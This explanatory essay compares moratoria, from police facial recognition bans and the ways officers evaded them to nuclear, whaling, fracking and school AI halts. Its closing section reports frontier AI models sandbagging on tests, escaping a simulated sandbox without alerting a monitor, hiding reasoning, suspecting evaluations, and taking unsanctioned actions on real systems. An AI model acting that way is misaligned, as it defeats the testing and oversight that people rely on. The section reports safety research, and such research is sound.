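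### Searches by neighbouring forces

Police in cities with bans can ask colleagues elsewhere to run searches for them. MacMillan found that after Austin's 2020 ban, its officers received the results of at least 13 searches from police in Leander, a suburb. Emails show that Austin officers explicitly asked for them in at least six cases between May 2022 and January 2024. Austin's council had anticipated this and forbidden the use of "information obtained" from facial recognition except in emergencies. One detective's email mentioned a referral from the robbery unit, so more than one officer knew about the practice.

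In San Francisco, police asked outside agencies to run at least five facial recognition searches, none of which produced a match. The department accepted that these requests broke the ordinance, but the city did not penalize it. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, says officers also sent pictures of suspects to other forces, knowing that some would run searches without being asked. The department denies this.

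Other bans may deliberately allow police to use results from outside sources. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition Despite Bans* (2021) quoted the police chief of Northampton, Massachusetts, as saying officers could use results from outside agencies and businesses. An ACLU lawyer replied that the town's ban contained no such exception. In nearby Easthampton, police said they could accept matches from other police forces but not from businesses.

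San Francisco's violations came to light partly because police disclosed their requests in an annual report that the city required. Reporters learned about the violations in Austin from public records requests and confidential sources. A city with neither a reporting duty nor persistent reporters could appear to have an effective ban while its police were violating it. Even a well-enforced ban has limited reach, because regional intelligence centres send leads to local police without being asked.

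### Live alerts in New Orleans

The New Orleans police worked with Project NOLA, a nonprofit founded by the former police officer Bryan Lagarde. It collects video from about 5,000 cameras on private property, some 200 of which can recognise faces. From early 2023 it sent alerts to officers' phones when a camera identified someone on its watch list.

The New Orleans city council had allowed police to use facial recognition to search for particular suspects in violent crimes but forbidden them to use it to track people in public. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) found that alerts from the cameras had contributed to dozens of arrests, including at least four of people charged only with nonviolent crimes. Police left all of these cases out of their reports to the council. Most of the arrest reports the newspaper examined did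 not mention facial recognition either.

The approved route had led to only one arrest since October 2022, according to police records, and investigators complained that it was slow. Project NOLA claimed at least 34 arrests, though nobody can check that number. This difference gave officers a strong reason to avoid the safeguards.

The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025. Jason Williams, the district attorney, who had helped write the 2020 ban as a council member, argued that a tip from Lagarde was no different from a call by a neighbour looking out of a window. The comparison fails for cases in which detectives asked Lagarde to find someone. The ban allowed officials to use a face match only if the city had neither requested nor known about the search. That rule would probably have covered the alerts.

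*Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) described a proposed ordinance to authorise the network. The council postponed its decision in September (Axios, *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025), and the proposal did not advance. Lagarde's staff still send police what he calls "unsolicited" tips (Michigan Public, *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?*, 2025). Kirkpatrick would prefer the city to run its own live system, which the council could at least supervise, but local privacy campaigners fear that state or federal agencies would take control of it.

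### Companies that stopped selling

In June 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, three large technology companies restricted their facial recognition products within four days of one another. IBM said it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon paused police use of its program, Rekognition, for a year. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law grounded in human rights.

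Congress has passed no such law, and Microsoft extended its policy in 2024 by barring American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. Its terms forbid police departments to use Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations, except to find missing people. The pause does not cover every investigator, and in January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI had started a project using Rekognition. IBM signed a contract in 2023 to build a biometric system for Britain's Home Office that includes face matching, and argued that the system was not a general-purpose product.

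Police could still get the technology, because specialist firms supplied most of it and did not join the pause. Clearview AI, whose program the Leander police used, has a database of billions of pictures copied from social media and other websites. A voluntary halt works when nearly everyone capable of doing the work joins it, as the biologists did in 1974. In this case, the companies that paused gave up a small line of business that their rivals could take over.

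A pause by a dominant company might have had more effect. Axon, the largest American supplier of police body cameras, decided in 2019 not to add face matching to them after its ethics board advised that the technology was not reliable enough. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras with face matching. No outside body had to agree that the objection no longer applied before Axon reversed its decision.

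### What proof would lift a ban

The San Francisco and Boston bans have no expiry date and set no conditions for repeal, so supporters of facial recognition have to win a new vote to overturn them. Supporters can offer evidence, but no particular result obliges either council to act.

Portland came closest to naming a safety standard for ending its ban. In the City of Portland's *Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by private entities*, the council found that it should take precautions "until these technologies are certified and safe to use" and civil liberties issues were resolved. It noted that cities had no formal certification process. But the clause that ends the ban requires only that the city adopt "an appropriate model" for regulating the technology. The council could therefore lift the ban without certification, or keep it even after every program had passed a test.

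Virginia legislators adopted the 98% performance threshold when they lifted the 2021 ban, so nobody could have ended the ban by meeting it.

Members of Congress have proposed a more precise moratorium. Mills (2026) reports in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* that five Democratic lawmakers, including Senator Ed Markey and Representative Pramila Jayapal, reintroduced the bill on 25 September 2026. It would stop federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems and require states to pass matching bans to receive certain federal grants. Under the version first introduced in 2020, agencies could resume use only if Congress expressly authorised it in a law that set minimum accuracy rates, including by gender, skin colour and age. The bill has failed to pass in every Congress since then.

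Better accuracy would not satisfy every critic. Marvin Arnold, a campaigner in New Orleans, argued in 2020 that waiting for a technical fix was "missing the point", because the software's bias came from deep-rooted inequities and would last as long as racism did. He also objected that the police had hidden their use of the technology, which no accuracy test would address. A perfectly accurate system would be better at tracking people who have done nothing wrong. Accuracy tests cannot prevent this, so a city that objects to constant identification needs rules on who may search, for what and with whose permission.

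### Europe's limits on live identification

Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; or to look for suspects in serious crimes listed in the act. Each use needs prior approval from a judge or an independent authority, except in urgent cases, when police must request it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results.

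The police must show in every case that the search is necessary and proportionate, so they bear the burden of proof even if the program improves. National governments must also pass their own laws before their police can use the exceptions, and they may adopt stricter rules or allow none of the exceptions.

The Act regulates searches of recorded video but does not prohibit them, although police could use recordings to follow a person's movements almost as closely as with live facial recognition. It does ban the mass copying of faces from the internet or security cameras to build databases, which is how Clearview built its own.

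### Licence-plate readers

American cities have recently turned to another tool for tracking people, cameras that record the number plate, time and place of every passing car. New Orleans removed a ban on them from its 2020 ordinance before passing it. Since then many police forces have joined networks that let them search one another's records. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local police had searched the network of Flock Safety, a leading supplier, on behalf of federal immigration agents. A council that approved the cameras to find stolen cars could not easily restrict the data to that use.

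In October 2026 a San Diego council committee voted to end the city's use of Flock's license plate readers (Bowen, 2026, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR*). On 16 November the full council voted against the city's surveillance cameras (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams*), though Mayor Todd Gloria could veto the decision. Unlike the cities that banned facial recognition before their police depended on it, San Diego was removing a tool already in daily use.

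Other councils have preferred conditions to bans. In August, Urbana, Illinois, began to require council approval for new police technology and databases, according to WAND's *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations*. The police must therefore justify each purchase in advance, and campaigners don't need a new ban for each invention. In September a committee of Maui's council voted 7–1 for safeguards on plate readers but deferred a bill on facial recognition, as Maui Now's *Maui Council panel advances license plate reader bill* (2026) reported. Maui's police had not yet started using facial recognition, so a limit would have disrupted their work as little as Boston's ban disrupted police work there in 2020.

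## How moratoria end: expiry dates, renewals and lifting conditions

Some of the police bans ended by a vote, one ended on a set date, and several have no written provision for ending. A moratorium's exit clause determines who can end it, what they must establish first, and what happens if nobody acts, which matters most when the people in charge disagree.

Suppose that two chambers and a governor must all agree to change the law, and that each has a 70% chance of favouring a halt, independently of the others. A halt with an expiry date continues only if all three agree to renew it, which has a 34% chance. A halt without one ends only if all three agree to repeal it, so it has a 97% chance of continuing. Politicians influence one another, which narrows the gap, but repealing an indefinite halt still takes the same three approvals as renewing a temporary one.

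| Halt | Exit clause | If nobody acts | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition on police body cameras, California | Expiry date | Ends | Lapsed in 2023 |
| Modified crops, Switzerland | Expiry date, renewed five times | Ends | Lasting, until 2030 |
| New nuclear plants, California | Federal approval of waste disposal | Continues | Lasting |
| Commercial whaling | Review by 1990 | Continues | Lasting, but evaded by a few countries |
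| Fracking, New York | Completion of an official review | Continues | Became a ban |
| Fracking, England | Compelling new evidence, as judged by ministers | Continues | Lifted and restored in 2022 |
| Overland supersonic flight, United States | None | Continues | Repeal proposed |

The 2014 and 2025 funding pauses on virus research were also set to continue by default, since both were to last until officials finished a new policy.

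### Waiting for a federal waste site

In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear power plants until there was a way to dispose of their most radioactive waste. *Section 25524.2* of the California Public Resources Code (2019) requires the state's Energy Commission to find that a demonstrated means of permanent disposal exists and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. The commission then reports to the legislature and waits 100 legislative days, during which either house can reject the finding by majority vote. If the commission reconsiders and reaches the same finding again, only a statute passed by both houses can block it. The law exempts the reactors at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre, which were already under way.

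Nobody has ever used this procedure. The federal government was supposed to start collecting spent fuel by 1998, but its plan for a repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada stalled. According to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026), the Energy Commission has never found that an approved disposal technology exists. A company that wants to build a reactor in California can do little about this, even with a safer design, because only the federal government can approve a means of disposal, and federal officials lose nothing if California goes without reactors. Finland has built a deep repository for its own spent fuel, but the California condition requires approval by an American agency.

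The state had a legal reason for choosing such an awkward condition. When the utility Pacific Gas & Electric challenged the law, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in 1983 because the state had acted on economic grounds, since nobody could know what the waste would eventually cost. Radiation safety is a federal matter, so a state halt that depended on proof of reactor safety would probably have failed in court.

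The halt also discouraged officials from studying nuclear power. Lisa Calderon, a member of the state Assembly, said California's energy agencies had left new reactors out of their 2021 models of a clean electricity supply because of the moratorium. Her bill originally exempted reactors with federally licensed designs, the Davis Vanguard (2026) reported. Legislators cut it down to a study shortly before a hearing, and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. *AB 2647* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the Energy Commission until 1 January 2028 to report and requires it to recommend changes to the moratorium, which continues until legislators act on those recommendations.

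The U.S. Department of Energy's *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium?* (2024) counts 16 states that have restricted new reactors since the 1970s. Some required a federal waste site first, others required a public vote or the legislature's consent, and Minnesota banned construction outright. By 2026 six had fully repealed their restrictions, according to *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*, a list from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group. They did so even though the country still has no permanent site for spent fuel.

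New Jersey ended its de facto nuclear moratorium by replacing a condition that nobody could meet. Its coastal development law had required a federally approved method of waste disposal. A law signed in April 2026 lets the state approve a plant if its waste is stored safely and in compliance with federal rules (*New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium*, Nuclear News, 2026). Operating plants already store their spent fuel under such rules. Illinois lifted its ban in two steps, first allowing reactors of up to 300 megawatts under a 2023 law, then removing the remaining restrictions at the start of 2026.

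The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *What is a Nuclear Power Plant Construction Moratorium?* (2026) attributes the repeals to rising electricity demand, climate targets and the hope of new jobs. Penn's *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (2026) reports that California's legislators have also become less worried about spent fuel and more worried about reaching 100% clean electricity by 2045. As with the New Orleans ban on facial recognition, the benefit the states were giving up had grown. For decades the halts had made little difference, because companies were hardly building reactors anywhere in the country. The two completed in Georgia by 2024 were the first new ones in more than 30 years.

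While some moratoria are being lifted, a New York state senator plans to propose a new two-year moratorium on nuclear projects, just as the governor wants to build more of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*.

### A review date that passed

The International Whaling Commission, the treaty body that sets catch limits, voted 25 to 7 in July 1982 to reduce the limits for commercial whaling to zero from the 1986 season. Whalers had depleted one species after another, and scientists disagreed about how many whales were left. The commission was to assess the decision's effects on whale stocks and consider setting other limits by 1990 at the latest.

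The 1990 date triggered only a review, and the zero limits remained unless three-quarters of the voting members agreed to replace them. Just over a quarter of those members could therefore keep the moratorium in place indefinitely, whatever the review found.

The commission's Scientific Committee finished the scientific work, but late. It devised a formula that calculates a catch limit from past catches and estimates of abundance, with lower limits where the estimates are less certain, and tested it in simulations with badly wrong data. In 1993 the committee's chair, Philip Hammond, resigned because the commission had not acted on the committee's unanimous recommendation. The commission accepted the formula the following year but would not use it until members agreed on a system of inspection, and those talks broke down in 2006.

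By then many governments objected to killing whales at all. In 2018 members voted 40 to 27 for a declaration that commercial whaling was no longer necessary. A lifting condition based on whale numbers could not have satisfied those governments, just as accuracy tests could not satisfy some critics of facial recognition.

Whaling countries got around the moratorium in three ways. The treaty lets a member opt out of a decision by objecting within a set period. Norway did so and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan also objected but withdrew its objection under American pressure. It relied instead on a treaty clause on scientific permits. Under one research programme, its whalers killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales between 1987 and 2005, and the meat was sold. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the permits for the successor programme were not for scientific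 research. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters. Iceland left in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation against the moratorium.

Even so, the halt has had a large effect. The three countries together now catch roughly a thousand whales a year, compared with tens of thousands a year for the industry in the 1960s. Catches had fallen well before 1982 as whales became scarce, so the moratorium accounts for only part of the decline, but it probably prevented whaling from reviving as stocks recovered.

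### Fracking in New York and England

Fracking releases gas or oil by pumping fluid into rock at high pressure. In July 2008 New York's governor, David Paterson, ordered a new environmental review of large-scale fracking. The state issued no permits while the review continued, so no vote on a moratorium was needed. The state published a draft review in 2009 and a revised draft in 2011, and in 2012 it asked its health department for a separate opinion.

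That opinion, published in December 2014, found significant gaps in the evidence on health and advised against fracking until there was enough information to judge the risks and whether the state could manage them. The environment department formally prohibited fracking in 2015, and legislators wrote the prohibition into law in the 2020 budget. In the first six years, gas companies had no decision to challenge because the state was still studying the matter, so the delay had the same effect as a refusal even though the state had made no finding of harm.

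Companies drilled thousands of wells into the same rock formation in Pennsylvania during the review. New York could therefore learn from Pennsylvania's experience without allowing any wells of its own, which would not be possible under a worldwide halt. In 2024, New York legislators closed a gap in the 2020 law, which covered only water-based fracking, after a company proposed using carbon dioxide instead.

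Lifting England's halt on fracking depended on ministers. In August 2019 fracking near Blackpool caused an earthquake of magnitude 2.9, far above the 0.5 at which operators had to pause. In November the government announced that it would give no further consents without compelling new evidence. It did not specify who would judge the evidence or what magnitude would be acceptable.

Liz Truss's government lifted the moratorium on 22 September 2022, while gas prices were very high because of the war in Ukraine. The same day it published a review by the British Geological Survey, which found that earthquakes caused by fracking were still difficult to forecast. Ministers argued that companies had fracked only three test wells in the country, so more drilling was needed to collect the missing data. This is the argument from learning by use in Gans's model, but it is not what the 2019 condition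 required. Truss resigned in October, and Rishi Sunak's government restored the moratorium on 27 October, although the geological evidence had not changed since it was lifted.

A minister can lift a halt that an earlier minister announced. New York's halt also began as an executive decision, but its supporters put it into statute while they had the votes.

### A ban on speed

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight* (Scata, 2025), a set of slides by an FAA official, says the agency did so "because of inconclusive results of research" on the effects of sonic booms. In the best-known experiment, in 1964, the government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months, producing 1,253 booms. At the end, about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could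 not learn to live with the booms.

The ban on supersonic flight had no expiry date, no condition for lifting it and no requirement to review the research. It also limited speed instead of noise, so an aircraft that flew faster than sound without an audible boom would still have broken it. This removed much of the commercial reason to develop such an aircraft. Companies could apply for special authorizations for tests, but an airline cannot plan a route network around test authorizations.

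In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal its ban on civil supersonic flight within 180 days. The agency published its proposal on 2 July 2026, seven months after the deadline. DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026) explains that the FAA would replace the ban with an interim rule and set permanent noise standards for the aircraft later. Operators would need the agency's approval, and the pressure wave at ground level could not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 1.9 for Concorde.

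Under the FAA's proposed rule for supersonic overland flight, operators would have to show compliance through "measurement, modeling, or other methods", according to Holland & Knight (2026). The rule would replace the ban with an approval regime that puts the burden of proof on the operator and sets a standard a company can meet by its own efforts. Congress is considering a parallel bill (Greenberg Traurig, *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*). The 1973 ban remains in force until the FAA adopts a final rule. It is still in place after the retirement of Concorde, the only supersonic airliner to have flown to the United States in regular service.

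The order to end the ban came before any FAA finding that the ban should end. Still, a better rule in 1973 could have included the condition the agency has now proposed.

### What expiry dates do in practice

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen made the main case for temporary laws in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). Legislators who know little about a new risk can act early, learn while the law is in force, and decide again with better information. A temporary law also takes less effort to pass because opponents resist it less, but each renewal takes effort again. Gersen thought such laws could correct for panic after a disaster, since the second vote comes when people are calmer.

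There is some evidence that an expiry date makes a law easier to pass. In *Sunsets and Federal Lawmaking* (2015), Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel studied bills in the US Congress of 2007 and 2008 and found that including an expiry date raised a bill's chance of passing. Supporters of a moratorium may therefore accept an expiry date to get it passed.

The evidence that legislators learn before they renew is weaker. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act of 1974, a response to bombings in Birmingham, had to be renewed regularly. Parliament renewed it for a quarter of a century, often after short debates, and then replaced it with a permanent act. In the United States, 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made 14 of them permanent a few months later. Canada's Parliament, by contrast, let two emergency powers lapse in 2007 but restored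 them in 2013. John Ip's *Sunset Clauses and Counterterrorism Legislation* (2013) compares the three countries and finds a mixed record.

Tax law has a similar pattern, though security laws may be unusual because few politicians want to be blamed for the next attack. In 1998 Congress imposed a three-year moratorium on taxing internet access, renewed it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. Rebecca Kysar argued in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that expiring tax provisions mainly benefit politicians, who can collect campaign money from the same lobbyists each time a renewal comes up.

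Starting with Colorado in 1976, about three dozen American states adopted a stronger design for their own agencies, requiring some to close on a set date unless legislators renewed them after a formal review. About a dozen states had dropped or suspended the scheme by 1990, largely because the reviews took a lot of time and closed few important agencies. Texas kept it and has abolished dozens of mostly small bodies. In 2017, however, a dispute over unrelated bills stopped Texas legislators from renewing the board that licenses doctors, and the governor had to call a special session to save it. An expiry date gives bargaining power to anyone who can block a renewal, including people who have no objection to the law.

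A moratorium can be renewed routinely for decades and then lapse suddenly. From the early 1980s, Congress barred new oil leases in many American coastal waters by adding a clause to each annual budget. It dropped the clause in September 2008, a few months after petrol passed $4 a gallon, although the environmental risk of an oil well had not fallen.

An expiry date guarantees that legislators will vote on a moratorium again, but not that they will have new evidence. To make it likely that they learn something before the vote, the drafters have to fund research on the risk, require the results some months before the expiry date and specify which results would justify ending the moratorium. Even then, legislators can ignore the results, as the Swiss Parliament did with the research on genetically modified crops.

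### Two end dates in Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026 officials told a committee of the Los Angeles school board that students could no longer use generative AI on the district's devices. The halt covers about 378,000 students in the country's second-largest school district. Blume (2026) reported in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* that senior administrators had imposed it on their own authority and that board members learned of it at the meeting. Until then, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools after taking lessons on using technology responsibly.

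Officials said that the halt applied for the current school year, and also that AI would be unavailable "until further notice". If the halt ends with the school year, students regain access in 2027 unless someone extends it, so parents who oppose AI would have to win a new decision. If it lasts until further notice, students stay blocked until administrators or the board act, so supporters of AI have to make the case for lifting it. It is also unclear who would have to decide, since board members learned of the policy from their own staff.

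LAUSD has a timetable for deciding on its student AI restrictions, but nobody has said what effect on learning would justify restoring access or how officials would measure it. A district spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the restrictions apply while the district reviews teaching uses and safeguards, and that the committee will recommend a policy by the end of the school year. The committee's last scheduled meeting is on 7 April 2027. Its chair, Kelly Gonez, does not expect "a pause for forever", according to *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026).

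The halt is also narrow. A filter blocks AI tools on school laptops and tablets, and on personal devices when students sign in with a school account. Otherwise, students can do their homework with a chatbot on their own phones. Teachers may still use AI. Comparing test results from before and after the halt will be a poor measure of AI's effect, because many students will have kept using it.

Los Angeles has reversed a similar policy before. The district blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York City did so weeks later. By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to embrace the chatbot, and by August the Los Angeles superintendent was considering looser rules (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Those few months left little time for research on how the software affected learning.

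A quiet reversal would be harder now, because parents have organised. According to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026), New York announced a one-year halt on the same day for students up to the eighth grade, and Chicago school board candidates are signing a pledge for a three-year one. New York campaigners have objected to planned AI pilots in some schools, but a well-run pilot could supply the necessary evidence, which a one-year halt is too short to produce by itself.

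Suppliers can also make a moratorium harder to continue. In November 2026 Google said that schools could use its search engine only if they opted in to AI, and the Los Angeles district was reviewing its options (Yu, 2026, *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?*). If the district opts in, the moratorium could shrink before the committee reports, even though nobody has decided that AI is good for students.

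### The halts that people remember

The moratoria on whaling, fracking and nuclear power are easy to recall because they lasted for decades or collapsed publicly. They are unrepresentative, and probably make moratoria look more durable than most are.

Looking only at moratoria now in force exaggerates how long moratoria usually last, partly because long ones stay in the count for more years. Suppose that legislatures start ten moratoria every year, nine lasting one year and one lasting 30. After 30 years, 39 are in force at any time, and 30 of them are the long ones. About three-quarters of current moratoria are therefore 30-year ones, although only one in ten of those started lasts that long.

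Short halts are common in American towns, which often suspend building permits while they rewrite their zoning plans. California allows a city to do this for 45 days at first and for no more than two years in total. The first halt and each extension need a four-fifths vote and a finding that the development threatens public health, safety or welfare. Because state law caps the extensions, a city council cannot extend a halt indefinitely, as a national legislature can.

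The state nuclear restrictions are more useful than most examples because somebody has compiled a nearly complete list of them. Six of the 16 states have repealed their restrictions, and the others keep at least some limits. But the list covers only one industry in one country, and all 16 legislatures were reacting to the same accidents, electricity prices and federal failure to find a waste site, so the states are closer to one case than to 16 independent ones.

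A fairer test would take every halt that a set of legislatures passed in a given decade, including the obscure ones, and record how each ended. Without such a count, the cases illustrate how an exit clause works and how it can fail, but not how often either happens.

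## What evidence of safety a frontier AI developer can produce

A moratorium that lasts until someone shows a technology to be safe is temporary only if someone can produce the evidence. Drug makers regularly produce it, because the law requires evidence about one compound for a stated use. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has no fixed use. People use it to write software, explain chemistry or book travel, and as an agent it can work for hours without anyone checking each step.

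A developer who carried the burden of proof would first have to say which harms its evidence covers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into four groups: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of the model or its users' data, and social effects such as addiction.

### From missing abilities to monitoring

The most direct evidence is that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Testers cannot ask a model to cause a disaster, so they give it proxy tasks that resemble a step towards one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that a model that does badly on these tasks probably cannot cause the corresponding harm. This argument gets weaker as models improve. In June METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies AI agents, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on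 the model's abilities from the results. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this judgement partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

A model might also do badly in tests on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that some models could underperform strategically when told to. It had no evidence of models doing so unprompted, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

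Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to rely on safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and running separate programs that block them. Red teams measure how well these safeguards work by trying to get past them. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the institute could bypass the safeguards of every system it had tested. But the time its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations.

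Other tests examine what a model does when it has the ability and the opportunity to cause harm. For example, AISI simulates an AI company in which the model helps with safety research and could sabotage that research.

Outside auditors can repeat a developer's tests and look for problems it missed, and monitoring after release can reveal problems that everyone missed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before wider use inside the company. The model's most concerning behaviour emerged only later, while Anthropic was monitoring this wider use.

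The monitor is typically another AI model that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning. In the AISI technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In one AISI experiment, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox (a closed test environment) while a monitor checked only their actions. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, and the developer's safeguards were off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

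Reading a model's written reasoning also reveals less than it used to. Without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best model could do this only with problems that would take the student about six minutes.

### A worked safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with such results as evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965, and it has since spread to fields such as aviation, cars and healthcare.

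*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer claims that the assistant does not raise the expected harm from a particular kind of misuse above a threshold the developer sets in advance, not that the assistant is harmless. It focuses on misuse by novices with less than $30,000.

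Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a novice would need. A red team then tries to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer records how many answers each member obtains per hour. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban. The developer adds that time to the first team's results to estimate how much work the safeguards impose.

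An "uplift model" converts that work into risk, using experts' estimates of how long novices would keep trying and how likely they are to succeed in that time. Suppose 900 people a year would each spend three months on an attack before giving up, and 100 would spend a year. Each month of work has a 0.001% chance of success without the assistant and a 0.01% chance with it. The expected number of successful attacks is then 0.039 a year without the assistant and 0.39 with an unprotected one.

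If the safeguards take six months to get past, the 900 work without the assistant, and the other 100 have six months left to use it. The expected number of attacks falls to 0.087 a year, of which the assistant adds 0.048. That is below a T of 0.05, so the developer could release the assistant. If the safeguards held for only five months, the assistant would add 0.058, and the developer could not release it. Safeguards that held for only a few hours would leave nearly all of the extra risk.

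Risk can also change after release, so the red team keeps working and watches social media and black markets for new methods. The developer forecasts the risk a month ahead and commits to fixing the safeguards, or restricting access, before the forecast passes T.

The written case is a tree of claims in which each rests on those below it. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer must show, among other things, that the red team is more competent than the novices, that the requests are representative and that no other route to this kind of harm matters. It must also show that the model behaves in the tests as it will in use. If any of these claims is false, the estimate of risk may be far too low.

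Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the method. In other industries, engineers start the safety case during design and maintain it until they retire the system. They trust an aircraft because of decisions they made throughout its development, and a successful test flight is only part of the argument. Safety cases for AI tend to start with a finished model and argue that nobody has found a serious problem with it. Feakins and colleagues warn that this could lead to "paper safety", documents that confirm a decision already made. The criticism only partly applies to Clymer and colleagues' safety case, which covers the period after release in detail but includes little about how the developer trained the model.

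Published reports have started to follow this form. Anthropic's (2026) risk report for Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, set out a threat model, a method and the evidence. Three days later, the company clarified that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. A regulator who read only the first version could have thought the test was stronger than it was.

### Three million clean runs

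To support a claim that its model behaves catastrophically less than once in a million uses, a developer needs about 3 million runs without a failure, by the 3/n rule. At 10 cents a run, that would cost $300,000, which is little by the standards of drug testing. If each run is a long agent task costing $20, the total is $60 million, about the price of a pivotal drug trial. If the grader checking the runs misses half of all failures, the developer needs 6 million runs with no detected failure.

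In practice, testers do find failures, and developers fix them and test again. They then need to know how likely the next run is to reveal a new kind of failure. An old statistical method estimates this chance by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs. If 20 kinds of failure each appeared once in 10,000 runs, the estimated chance of a new kind on the next run is 0.2%. A developer who keeps checking this figure and stops at a favourable moment will tend to overstate safety. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) devised an upper bound on this chance that stays valid however often the developer checks, and tried it on records of real coding agents.

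The basic method of Li and colleagues and the 3/n rule both assume that each test run is an independent draw from the mix of uses after release. Li and colleagues can correct for a test mix that differs in a known way, but the real mix depends on users and is hard to know. If one prompt in a billion gets dangerous help from the model, three million random prompts have only a 0.3% chance of including it. An attacker, however, can search for such a prompt and publish it for others to reuse.

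The failure rate also depends on the situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched its records that year for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which the models might have had internet access. It found three incidents, one for every 47,000 transcripts, but missed a fourth in transcripts it had left out. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only the same four, one for every 120 million. All four happened in tests from a single supplier. In each, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

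The rate was much higher in AISI's own security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. Differences between the models explain some of the gap, but a developer that reported only the average across 481 million transcripts would hide nearly all of the risk.

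### Models that suspect a test

Testers also lose independence if the model responds to the test itself. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes an alignment evaluation in which researchers checked whether a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 behaved as its developer intended. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it might be in such an evaluation. 凤凰网 reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon went further and wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

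The 96% figure is how often Mythos 5.2 suspected an evaluation in one test, so it does not show that the model could tell tests from real work. If the model suspects an evaluation as often in its sessions with customers, testers have seen its normal behaviour. If it does so in only 1% of those sessions, testers have mostly seen the model in a state that customers rarely see. A developer would need to know the rate in both settings and how much the suspicion changes what the model does.

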